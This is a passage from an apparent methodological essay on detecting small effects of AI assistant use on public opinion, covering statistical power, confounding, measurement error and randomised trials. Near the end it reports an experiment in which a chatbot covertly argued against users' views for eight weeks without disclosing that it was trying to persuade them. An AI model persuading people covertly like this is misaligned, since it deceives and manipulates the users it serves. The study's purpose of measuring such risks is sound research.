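| Ten outcomes, each tested at 0.5% | 1.70 | 650,000 |

Testing whether two equal subgroups differ by a full point would take 2.6 million people. Replacing the four questions with one yes/no question changes the reliability multiplier to 2 and the baseline multiplier to 0.8, which raises the required sample from 650,000 to about 1.7 million people. Randomising whole towns or schools instead of individuals would usually raise the figure further.

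Low compliance increases the required sample size the most, so money is best spent first on improving compliance. If three-quarters of participants, rather than half, actually changed their AI use, the study would need 289,000 people instead of 650,000. Splitting participants evenly between groups would lower that to 185,000, and declaring one main outcome in advance would lower it further, to about 109,000.

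This is still a very large survey. DiGiuseppe and Robison paid participants $12 to $13 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute questionnaire costs about a dollar per person, so two questionnaires for 650,000 people would cost more than a million dollars in payments alone.

### When a small study finds an effect

Researchers who can't afford such a sample may run a smaller study, but a significant result from it will probably be misleading. With 2,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error on a yes/no question is about 2.2 points, so only an estimate of at least 4.4 points is significant. If the true effect is one point, any significant estimate in the right direction is more than four times the true size.

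Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed that researchers calculate two quantities alongside power. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The *sign error rate* is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. They found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%. Applying their method to a true effect of one point gives these figures:

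| People in two equal groups | Power | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7% | 11% | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 40,000 | 52% | below 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 78,400 | 80% | below 0.1% | 1.1 |

Suppose a hundred teams each run the study with 2,000 people. About seven will get a significant result, and they will report an effect of about five points on average. One of the seven may well report that AI moved opinion in the opposite direction. If journals prefer significant findings, readers will see a handful of large effects, perhaps with a dispute over their direction, and nothing from the other 93 teams.

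Gelman and Carlin worked through a real case with similar numbers. A 2007 study of 2,972 Americans found that 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, a statistically significant difference. But research on sex ratios suggested the true difference was well under one point. Even if it had been a full point, a significant result from that study would have had a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction and would have been about eight times too large on average. If the true difference were 0.3 points, the chance of a wrong direction would be 40%, and the result would be about 25 times too large on average.

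The estimate of 0.14 SD for GPT-4o's default history summaries may have the same problem. With equal groups, its standard error was about 0.065 SD. If the true effect was half as large, at 0.07 SD, the experiment had only 19% power, and statistically significant estimates from it would average about 0.16 SD. An estimate of 0.14 SD would therefore be unsurprising. The experiment alone can't show which effect size is right, which is why Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect come from outside evidence. A researcher who plans the next study around 0.14 SD would recruit 1,600 people, but would need 6,400 if the true effect is 0.07 SD.

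Lakens (2025) objects to these calculations in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, arguing that the sign error rate is conceptually incoherent and adds nothing to the error rates statisticians already have. He would rather teach researchers about the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would reach significance, which is 4.4 points in the study with 2,000 people. Andrew Gelman replied under the post that he still recommends the calculations for most studies, though he seldom needs them himself because he rarely singles out significant results in his own work. They disagree about which tool to use, but both accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates. For a small study of AI and beliefs, the critical effect size is enough to show researchers this problem.

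### When a study finds nothing

The 93 teams without a significant result could make a different mistake and report that AI has no effect. Suppose one of them studies 2,000 people and estimates a shift of 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.2 to 4.6 points. The data are compatible with no effect, the true one-point effect, and an effect large enough to decide most close elections.

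Now suppose a study of 100,000 people gets the same estimate, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.8 points. This result isn't significant either, but it is evidence against a shift of one point in either direction. Readers can see this difference from the two studies' intervals, but not from a report that both results were "not significant."

An *equivalence test* turns this reasoning into a formal procedure. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about, say one point. They then test two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the effect is one point or more, and that it is minus one point or less. If they reject both, they can conclude that the effect lies between −1 and 1. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. In the larger study, the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 points, so both hypotheses are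 rejected.

Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size. If AI has no effect, a study without baseline measures needs about 85,600 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point shift in either direction, compared with 78,400 to detect a shift of that size. Ruling out a half-point shift takes about 343,000.

A very large study can also find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. With a million people and an estimate of 0.3 points, the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5, entirely above zero but below one point.

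The number of people needed then depends on the smallest effect of interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison set theirs at 0.15 SD, which corresponded to a 25% fall in the chatbot's persuasiveness, but they say they have "no scientific justification for this number". They reasoned that a chatbot 25% less persuasive would still be very persuasive. For population shifts, elections offer a more natural standard. If a candidate leads by one point, half a point of the electorate switching sides erases the lead. A researcher who cares about close elections should try to rule out a shift of half a point. One who cares about slow changes might need a stricter limit, because a shift of 0.2 points a year adds up to two points over a decade.

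A large trial can pass an equivalence test even when the whole public's beliefs have shifted, if ambient exposure to AI has changed the control group's beliefs as much as the assistant has changed its users' beliefs.

### Election surveys and advertising experiments

In 2002 the political scientist John Zaller examined whether election surveys were large enough to detect the effects of media coverage. He showed that even effects of 5 or 10 percentage points are often very hard to detect without thousands of observations, according to *Studying Media Events in the European Social Surveys* (Pollock, Barabas and colleagues, 2014).

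The formula gives 784 people for a ten-point effect, but it assumes equal groups and accurate records of who was exposed. If only 10% of respondents saw the coverage, the study needs about 2,200 people. If respondents' reports of what they watched or read also have a reliability of 0.5, it needs about 4,400. Detecting a five-point effect under the same conditions takes over 17,000. For decades, then, a survey that found no media effect was only weak evidence that there was none.

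Pollock and colleagues combined five rounds of the European Social Survey with a record of news events and used several research designs to examine nearly 900 major domestic events. They found few significant effects overall, which they attribute partly to the number of observations and partly to the timing and design of the comparisons. The survey interviewed about 1,900 people per country in each round. Even if half of them had been exposed to an event and half had not, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 6.4 points.

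Advertisers have much larger samples, can randomise, and have records of what people bought, which are more accurate than survey answers. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of customers. The firms spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. But the median confidence interval for the return on this spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical firm could not tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

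*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the study, explains why. In a representative campaign, advertising cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales were $7 per person, but most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. The effect of a successful campaign was therefore 0.35/75, or 0.0047 standard deviations. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect that effect 74% of the time. By the two-group formula, 80% power requires about 1.4 million people.

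Lewis and Rao also found that ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to show reliably whether a break-even campaign had any effect on customers at all. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from zero, and none could distinguish a 10% return from zero. In belief studies too, showing that AI shifts opinion at all is easier than showing whether the shift is half a point or one point, but forecasting the political consequences requires knowing the size of the shift.

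DiGiuseppe and Robison's target effect of 0.15 SD is about 32 times the effect of that representative campaign, and 15 times the population shift of 0.01 SD estimated earlier. Their plan suited their question, which was how a warning affects a conversation minutes later. With the same power and optimistic *R*², detecting an effect of 0.01 SD would require about 210,000 people in two groups.

One response is to give up on experiments and compare people who already use AI with people who don't, since there are far more of them. Lewis and Rao considered doing the same in advertising and found that it makes the problem worse. When two equal groups differ by *d*, group membership explains only *d*²/4 of the variation in the outcome. For their representative campaign this share was 0.0000054, so an unmeasured difference between people who saw the advertisements and people who did not could bias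 the estimate by much more than the true effect, even if it explained only a ten-thousandth of the variation in sales. For a belief effect of 0.01 SD the share is 0.000025. If an unmeasured difference between users and non-users explains a ten-thousandth of the variation in a belief, the comparison is off by 0.02 SD, twice the size of that effect.

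## Comparing AI users with non-users

The cheapest way to look for an effect of AI use on beliefs is to ask a few thousand people whether they use AI and what they think about some issue, then compare the answers of users and non-users. If the effect is only a point or two, this comparison is close to worthless on its own. The main problem is selection into use, since surveys have found that users and non-users differ in education, age, sex and interest in politics.

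### Who uses AI, and who uses it for politics

AI users tend to be more educated than non-users. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of people with at least a bachelor's degree. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* reports on a German survey of 1,461 people in the two weeks before the European elections of June 2024. Of the AI users, 53.5% had higher education, compared with 39.1% of the whole sample, which implies about 28% of non-users. With a gap of that size, if graduates are ten points more likely than other people to favour a policy, users will be about two and a half points more likely to favour it than non-users, even if AI has changed nobody's mind.

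Age can also confound the comparison. The median German user was in their thirties, while the median for the whole sample was in the forties. If support for a policy falls by two points with each decade of age, and users are ten years younger on average, age alone produces a two-point gap. What people do with AI also varies with age. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults that asked about five kinds of use, from practical tasks to role-play. Among people who used AI at least weekly, each extra decade of age was associated with 16% to 26% lower odds of each kind.

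Sex can create a gap between users and non-users, as in the earlier nuclear power example, but the direction of the bias depends on which use of AI a researcher studies. In the UK survey, men had 51% higher odds of using AI for role-play but 32% lower odds of using it for personal and emotional support.

Among the German users, 63.5% never used AI for general political information, and 1.4% did so very often. These figures are more than two years old, and political use may well be higher now. The users who did turn to AI for politics were more interested in politics and trusted the news media more. On five-point scales, each extra point of political interest went with 0.27 points more use of AI for political information, and each extra point of media trust went with 0.39 points more. People who follow politics closely also tend to know their party's positions and hold them firmly, so a survey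 could find that political users of AI have more partisan views even if AI had not made them more partisan.

Graduates were more likely to use AI, but among users, the better educated used it slightly less for election information and as a substitute for news. Education therefore biases comparisons of users with non-users in the opposite direction from comparisons of political users with other users.

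The heaviest users of AI for news also used more kinds of journalistic source: 4.5 of the six on the questionnaire, compared with 3.0 for other AI users. If newspapers or broadcasters changed these users' beliefs, an analyst who ignored news diet would wrongly attribute the change to AI. But adjusting for news diet could also be a mistake. If AI leads people to read more or less news, news diet is partly a result of AI use, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the analyst wants to measure. A single survey can't show whether people's AI use or their news diet came first.

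Among regular AI users, Enock and Margetts found no significant relationship between left–right position and four of the five kinds of use, and only a very small one for role-play. These results don't show whether political orientation is related to who becomes a user.

Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website whose members sign up for paid studies, and 92.7% of their respondents had tried an AI chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which they cite, put the UK figure at 58%. Their sample contains only about 146 people who had never used a chatbot or weren't sure. By the formula for unequal groups, a comparison with so few non-users needs 3.7 times as many people as an even split to detect the same difference. People who take paid surveys online but have never tried a chatbot are also probably not typical non-users.

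### The bias from one omitted trait

Researchers can work out how much bias a trait causes when they leave it out of the analysis. Let δ be the difference in the trait between users and non-users, in SD units, and let γ be the change in belief, also in SD units, that goes with one SD more of the trait among people with the same AI use. Then

$$\text{bias}=\delta\times\gamma$$

Curiosity about technology, which few opinion surveys measure, could bias the comparison even if its links to AI use and belief are modest. If users score 0.2 SD higher on it than non-users, and each SD of curiosity shifts belief by 0.15 SD, the bias is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 SD, or 1.5 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question.

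The 0.03 SD gap caused by curiosity is as large as the effect many researchers would be looking for. If half the public uses AI, and AI shifts each user's beliefs by 0.03 SD without affecting non-users, the population shift is 0.015 SD, slightly more than the 0.01 SD estimated earlier. A survey would then find a gap of 0.06 SD between users and non-users, half of it caused by AI and half by curiosity, and researchers could not separate the two using the survey data.

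Even if AI has no effect, the survey will tend to show a gap of 0.03 SD between users and non-users. As in the earlier example with men and women, a larger sample only makes the false result look more certain. The table assumes that answers to the question are evenly split and that there are equal numbers of users and non-users.

| People surveyed | Typical 95% confidence interval for the gap | Chance of reporting an effect that does not exist |
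|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −2.9 to 5.9 points | 10% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 to 3.5 points | 32% |
| 40,000 | 0.5 to 2.5 points | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 to 1.7 points | over 99.9% |

The biases from several omitted traits can add up or cancel, so adjusting for one trait does not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. If curiosity biases the gap by +0.03 SD and youth biases it by −0.03 SD, the raw comparison is unbiased, and adjusting for age alone leaves a bias of +0.03 SD.

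### When the belief comes first

*Reverse causation* occurs when a belief affects AI use, and an analyst reads the association as an effect of AI on belief. Beliefs about AI itself are the clearest example. Enock and Margetts asked people whether AI would create more harms than benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100. Regular users scored almost 19 points closer to the "benefits" end than other respondents, after adjustment for age, sex, education and politics. Their odds of trusting information from AI were also 3.3 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the topic. Using a chatbot may have reassured them, but people who expect a chatbot to be useless or dangerous are also less likely to use one, and that alone would produce a gap in the same direction.

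For other topics, a very weak tendency of this kind is enough to create a difference in belief between users and non-users. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a policy, and 51% of its supporters use AI but 49% of its opponents do. Even if AI has no effect on beliefs, 51% of users and 49% of non-users will support the policy.

Beliefs can also affect which assistant people choose. If conservatives come to prefer one company's chatbot and liberals another's, the two groups of customers will already disagree about taxes when they sign up. Comparing their views a year later would be a poor way to measure either chatbot's effect on them.

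People's questions depend on their beliefs too. Someone who worries about nuclear power asks about accidents, and someone who likes it asks about emissions. The answers will differ even if the model treats both people identically. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot also tends to favour a person's existing leaning. An analyst with transcripts would therefore find that people who read more arguments against nuclear power are more opposed to it, and could mistake this for persuasion.

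To solve this problem, researchers need to adjust for what people believed before they began using AI. Adjusting for age or education isn't enough. A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly can measure those earlier beliefs, but a single survey can't. Studies of news and political knowledge have the same problem. Barabas and Jerit (2009), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Media Coverage on Policy-Specific Knowledge*, list reciprocal causation among the weaknesses of research that relies on people's reports of their media habits.

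### Errors in reported use

Surveys usually measure AI use by asking people about it, and some of the answers are wrong. If the errors are random and use is the only explanatory variable, they shrink the estimated gap in beliefs between users and non-users towards zero. Suppose half the public uses AI and 10% of people in each group give the wrong answer about it. Then 10% of recorded users don't use AI and 10% of recorded non-users do, so the measured gap is only 80% of the true one. Some of these errors would be honest mistakes, since a person who only reads the AI summaries in search results may say they have never used AI.

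This problem is older in research on news. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, called the state of media-effects research "one of the most notable embarrassments of modern social science" and attributed many of its null results partly to careless measurement. He analysed interviews with 758 Americans, each questioned three times during the 1980 presidential campaign, and used the repeated answers to separate random error from real change. The question about watching network news had a reliability of 0.75, so with no other variables in the analysis, the estimated effect of news viewing would be three-quarters of its true size.

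When Bartels corrected for measurement error, the average effect of watching television news ranged from about 3 to 6 points on 100-point scales, depending on the type of opinion. Ordinary regression understated the effects of news exposure, in some cases by as much as half.

Bartels's analysis had several explanatory variables, and he warned that measurement error in any one of them generally biases the estimates for all the others, in directions that are hard to predict. Measurement error also limits how much bias adjustment can remove. Curiosity, for example, caused a bias of 0.03 SD. If researchers measure it with a question that has a reliability of 0.6, close to what Bartels found for people's own issue preferences, adjusting for the answers removes only about 60% of that bias. The remaining 0.012 SD is still 40% of the effect they are looking for, even though their report would list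 curiosity as a control.

Errors that vary between groups of people are harder to correct. *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior, 2009) compared survey answers from 2000 with ratings from Nielsen, a company that records viewing with meters attached to televisions. The survey answers implied that 85 to 110 million Americans watched the network news on a typical day for most of the year, while Nielsen estimated 30 to 35 million. People aged 18 to 34 overstated their viewing more than eightfold, and people over 55 about twofold. As a result, the average older person who reported three days of viewing a week had probably watched more than the average younger person who reported five.

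Prior suggests that people who can't remember how often they watched estimate it from their interest in politics. His companion paper, *Improving Media Effects Research Through Better Measurement* (2009), used experiments in two national surveys and found that poor recall and faulty inference, not a wish to look good, caused the over-reporting. It recommends telling respondents how often other people watch, which would be easy to try in surveys of AI use.

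Over-reporting of this kind can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose 40% of the public uses AI each week, and people interested in politics, who make up half the public, use it no more than anyone else, but one in five of the interested non-users wrongly claims to be a user. Interested people would then make up 57% of reported users and 44% of reported non-users. If they are ten points more likely than others to support a policy, reported users will be 1.2 points more supportive than reported non-users even if AI has no effect. If they are ten points less likely to support it, the gap will be the same size in the opposite direction. In that case, if using AI really raised support by one point, reported users would still appear about a third of a point less supportive than reported non-users.

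Better questions can reduce random error. Dilliplane, Goldman and Mutz (2013), in *Televised Exposure to Politics*, showed people lists of 49 television programmes with political content and asked which they watched regularly. In a panel of about 12,000 people, the number of programmes a person selected had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for a question about the hours of television watched the previous evening. The equivalent for AI would be a checklist of named products and tasks instead of a general question about how often people use AI.

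However, people can give the same wrong answer every time. *Debating How to Measure Media Exposure in Surveys* (Goldman and Warren, 2020) describes a dispute over the survey item for Fox News, which about 35% of respondents ticked. Prior objected that, by Nielsen's figures, only 10% to 13% of adults watched the channel for at least an hour in a two-week period. Dilliplane and her co-authors replied that Nielsen's system was faulty and missed viewing outside the home. With a looser standard of six minutes a month, the Nielsen figure was 26% to 30%. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as watching. Researchers will likewise have to decide what counts as using AI before they can use logs to check how accurate people's answers are.

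### Adjustment tested against experiments

Advertising researchers have tested how well adjustment works by comparing its results with those of randomized experiments. Facebook randomly assigns eligible users to a test group, which may see a campaign's advertisements, or a control group, which won't. Comparing the two groups gives the campaign's true *lift*, the percentage by which it raises purchases or some other outcome. Researchers can then estimate lift without the control group, by comparing people in the test group who saw the advertisements with those who didn't, adjusting for everything Facebook knows about them. If adjustment works, the two results should agree.

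Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared adjusted estimates with the results of 15 experiments containing 500 million observations. The two often disagreed, even after controlling for extensive demographic and behavioural data. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), summarising the work under the same title, report that the adjusted estimates overstated the effectiveness of advertising. In half the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three, whichever adjustment method the researchers used.

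That test covered only 15 experiments, and the methods may have improved since. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated it with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how the person would respond. They tried two methods. Matching compares people who had similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the advertisement and who buys, then measures how the errors in the two predictions are related.

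| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Machine learning did better than matching, but its median estimate for late steps was still almost five times the experimental estimate. In the version published a year later, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) report a median error of 62 percentage points for late steps, where the true median lift was 6%. They blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an auction to select the audience each time it can show an advertisement, and it doesn't keep the auction details the researchers would need.

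Comparisons of AI users and non-users are not necessarily wrong by the same factor as the advertising comparisons. Facebook's system shows advertisements to people who are likely to respond, so seeing one is closely tied to the outcome. No similar system assigns chatbots to people according to their views on, for example, nuclear power. However, an opinion survey has perhaps twenty background questions, and the effects on belief are so small that much weaker selection could hide them. The advertising results show that even controlling for thousands of variables does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

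### What careful analysts can do

Observational studies can adjust for more than demographics, and background data help most when they include people's reasons for using AI. The ten predictors in the German survey accounted for 21.6% of the variation in using AI for general political information. The unexplained 78.4% doesn't necessarily bias a comparison of users with non-users, because only reasons that also affect the belief being studied cause bias. One person may use AI because her employer bought a licence, and another may not use it because his phone is old. Those reasons may have nothing to do with their views on immigration. Researchers therefore need to know what the reasons are, and they can't learn this from the percentage alone.

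A *negative-control outcome* is something AI cannot have affected but that the same omitted traits probably did. How people voted in 2016 is an example, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Suppose that, after adjustment, users and non-users differ by 0.05 SD in their views on nuclear power and by 0.03 SD in their reported 2016 vote. The second gap must come from bias or from people misremembering their vote. If the bias were the same for both questions, the effect of AI on views about nuclear power would be 0.02 SD. That assumption is hard to defend for two such different questions, so the test is better for showing that adjustment has failed than for correcting the estimate.

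Across 23 surveys, Barabas and Jerit compared what the same respondent knew about topics with more and less media coverage. General curiosity and education affect a person's knowledge of both kinds of topic, so the comparison removes much of their influence. Researchers could do the same with AI if they knew which topics assistants slant, although a person's interest in a particular topic would still cause bias.

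An *instrument* is something that changes AI use but has no other connection to the belief. Suppose some employers buy AI licences for reasons unrelated to their workers' politics, and this raises AI use among their staff by 20 percentage points. If the staff are also 0.2 points more supportive of a policy than workers elsewhere, the implied effect on those who took up AI is 0.2 points divided by 20%, or one point. Dividing by 20% also multiplies any bias by five, so if workers at these firms were already 0.3 points more supportive, the estimate would be 1.5 points too high. As in an experiment with equally poor compliance, the study also needs 25 times as many participants as it would with full compliance.

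*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an omitted trait would have to be to explain a result. The bias formula gives the answer. With equal numbers of users and non-users, a trait that differs by δ explains δ²/4 of the variation in AI use, and in the absence of any AI effect it explains γ² of the variation in belief. If both shares equal *s*, then δ is 2√*s*, γ is √*s*, and the bias is 2*s*. The omitted trait therefore has to explain a share equal to half the observed gap:

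| Gap between users and non-users after adjustment | Share of the variation in both AI use and belief that one omitted trait must explain |
|---|---|
| 0.01 SD | 0.5% |
| 0.03 SD | 1.5% |
| 0.05 SD | 2.5% |
| 0.20 SD | 10% |
| 0.50 SD | 25% |

If a study finds an adjusted gap of 0.05 SD, an unmeasured trait that explains 2.5% of the remaining variation in AI use and 2.5% of the remaining variation in belief would account for the whole gap. For comparison, sex alone explains about 9% of the variation in support for nuclear power in Pew's 2025 survey. Researchers can also use a measured trait as a benchmark. If political interest differs by 0.25 SD between the groups, and each 1 SD increase in it shifts belief by 0.12 SD, leaving it out would have added 0.03 SD to the estimate. One unmeasured trait of the same strength would reduce the estimate from 0.05 to 0.02 SD, and two would make it negative.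 Readers can then judge whether the survey is likely to have missed two such traits, as most surveys of AI use probably have.

Confounding is a less likely explanation for a gap of 0.5 SD, because the omitted trait would have to explain a quarter of the variation in both AI use and the belief, and such a trait would be hard to overlook. Observational evidence similarly convinced scientists that smoking causes lung cancer because no plausible omitted trait was strong enough to explain the association. A good instrument can also support a conclusion about a smaller effect, provided the sample is large enough and the instrument affects the belief only through AI use.

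Comparisons of users with non-users can also rule out large effects. If a large survey that adjusts well for confounders finds a gap of less than one point, an effect of ten points on the average user is unlikely, because omitted traits or ambient exposure would have to hide more than nine points of it. A bias about as large as the one from curiosity in the earlier example would be enough to hide an effect of one point.

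## Randomised holdout groups and access experiments

Random assignment prevents confounding by traits that differ between users and non-users, including traits nobody has thought to measure. A researcher tosses a coin for each participant, gives an assistant to those who get heads, and later asks both groups the same question. The toss is unrelated to curiosity, age or party, so the groups differ in these only by chance. Both groups also live through the same news, so a secular trend shifts their average answers equally and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other.

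In a hypothetical sample, half the people support nuclear power. Over the next year, rising electricity bills add three percentage points to support among people with and without the assistant, and the assistant adds one more point among those who have it. In the final survey, support is 54% with the assistant and 53% without it, and the one-point difference is the belief effect. A before-and-after comparison of the assistant's users would have put the effect at four points.

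Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the sample grows. In the earlier example, users scored 0.2 SD higher than non-users on curiosity about technology, which biased the comparison by 0.03 SD. With 39,200 people in each of two random groups, the typical gap in curiosity would be about 0.007 SD and the resulting error about 0.001 SD. The confidence interval accounts for such chance errors.

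### Four things to randomise

A trial measures the effect of whatever the researchers randomised, which may not be "AI use" in general.

| Design | What the researchers randomise | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Whether a company withholds a product or feature from a user | What does this product add to everything else people can use? |
| Paid abstention | Whether a current user gets money to stop | What happens to users' beliefs when they give the product up for a while? |
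| Encouragement | Whether a person gets free access or a reason to start | What does the product do to people who use it because of the offer? |
| Version or behaviour | Which model people use, or how they use it | How do beliefs differ between one kind of AI use and another? |

Paying people to stop using a product is a suitable design when most of the relevant public already has it. The best-known precedents are experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online, but had no significant effect on polarisation, views of the candidates or turnout. Leaving Facebook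 may have lowered votes for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

Even those samples are small for the effects at issue here. An even split of 19,857 people has a minimum detectable effect of 0.04 SD without baseline measures, and 0.028 SD if baseline measures explain half the variation. A shift of 0.01 SD could easily have gone undetected.

Abstention trials also underestimate an assistant's effect because people keep some of the beliefs they formed before they stopped using it. If 40% of the effect is permanent, a trial that pays users of the assistant to give it up will measure at most 60% of the effect, however long they stay away.

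Encouragement avoids this problem because researchers can measure beliefs before people first use the product. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a month-long trial of this kind at a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They offered a random half of certain doctors' patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

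Only 17% of the patients who received the offer used the chatbot. Even so, the offer lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. These are intention-to-treat effects. To estimate the effect of using the chatbot, Chen and colleagues in effect divided by the take-up rate:

$$\frac{4.6}{0.17}\approx 27\text{ points}$$

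The division is valid only if the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it. It also multiplies the random error by about six. The result applies only to patients who would accept such an offer, and in this hospital they were more often young, male and employed. Although the trial measured prescriptions rather than beliefs, it is better evidence than a single-session experiment that a model's ordinary slant can affect decisions outside a survey.

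AI can also change what people do while barely changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups in July 2026. One group received information about past inflation, another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assistant generally advised people to spend less, and its advice changed how their expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty, explanations for inflation and understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

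This four-way design is efficient because everyone who had the conversation can be compared with everyone who did not. If the groups were equal in size, the minimum detectable effect of the conversation was about 0.09 SD without baseline measures. "Largely unchanged" is therefore compatible with belief effects of several points.

Randomising how people use AI is the easiest design to run when nearly everyone already uses it. In a four-week trial with OpenAI, first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later examined whether participants would rather discuss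 personal issues with a human or an AI. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when conversations turned personal.

Random assignment protects only part of such a result from selection bias. The researchers chose the assigned topics, but participants in the open-ended group decided how personal to be, and people who were already warming to AI may have confided in it more. The same problem affects Fang and colleagues' finding that heavier daily use went with greater loneliness. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

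The Meta project also changed what people saw while they kept using the product. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual algorithmic one. They found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. This counts against dramatic claims about echo chambers, but 0.12 SD equals six percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

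### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, applied the same idea to political persuasion by chatbots. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing its aim to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

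Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a yes/no policy question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The overt conversation therefore had about 11 times the effect on attitudes and 21 times the effect on the policy question, though the second ratio is very uncertain because a shift rounded to 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

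The group sizes and the quality of the baseline measures determine how much the small figure rules out. If the groups were equal in size, the comparison between the covert and unmodified chatbots included about 2,100 people. The table shows what that sample size implies.

| Assumption about baseline measures | Approximate 95% interval for the covert effect | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
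| They explain none of the variation | −0.05 to 0.12 SD | 0.12 SD |
| They explain half of it | −0.03 to 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |

If 3,160 is the number of people who enrolled, dropout during the eight weeks would widen these intervals. On either assumption, the experiment excludes a covert effect anywhere near 0.36 SD, but it doesn't exclude zero or effects of three or four points on an evenly split question. Detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD with 80% power would have required about 13,600 people across the two groups, even with the better baseline.

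An effect of 0.034 SD is "little" compared with that of the overt conversation, but it is more than three times the 0.01 SD population shift that researchers should plan for. If half the public used an assistant that moved each of them by 0.034 SD in the same direction, and nobody else changed, the population would shift by 0.017 SD, or about 0.85 percentage points on an evenly split question. A shift of that size could matter in a close election.

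However, Kalla's chatbot could not have produced that shift, because it argued against whatever each person already thought. It lowered support for the policy among supporters and raised it among opponents, and in an evenly divided public those changes would cancel out. The experiment measures how far a covert chatbot can move individuals, not what would happen if a widely used assistant leaned one way with everybody, including people who already agreed with it.

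Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, since chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, participants had to stay on the page with a persuasive chatbot for at least 30 seconds, whereas someone using an assistant at home may never mention a political issue such as the minimum wage.

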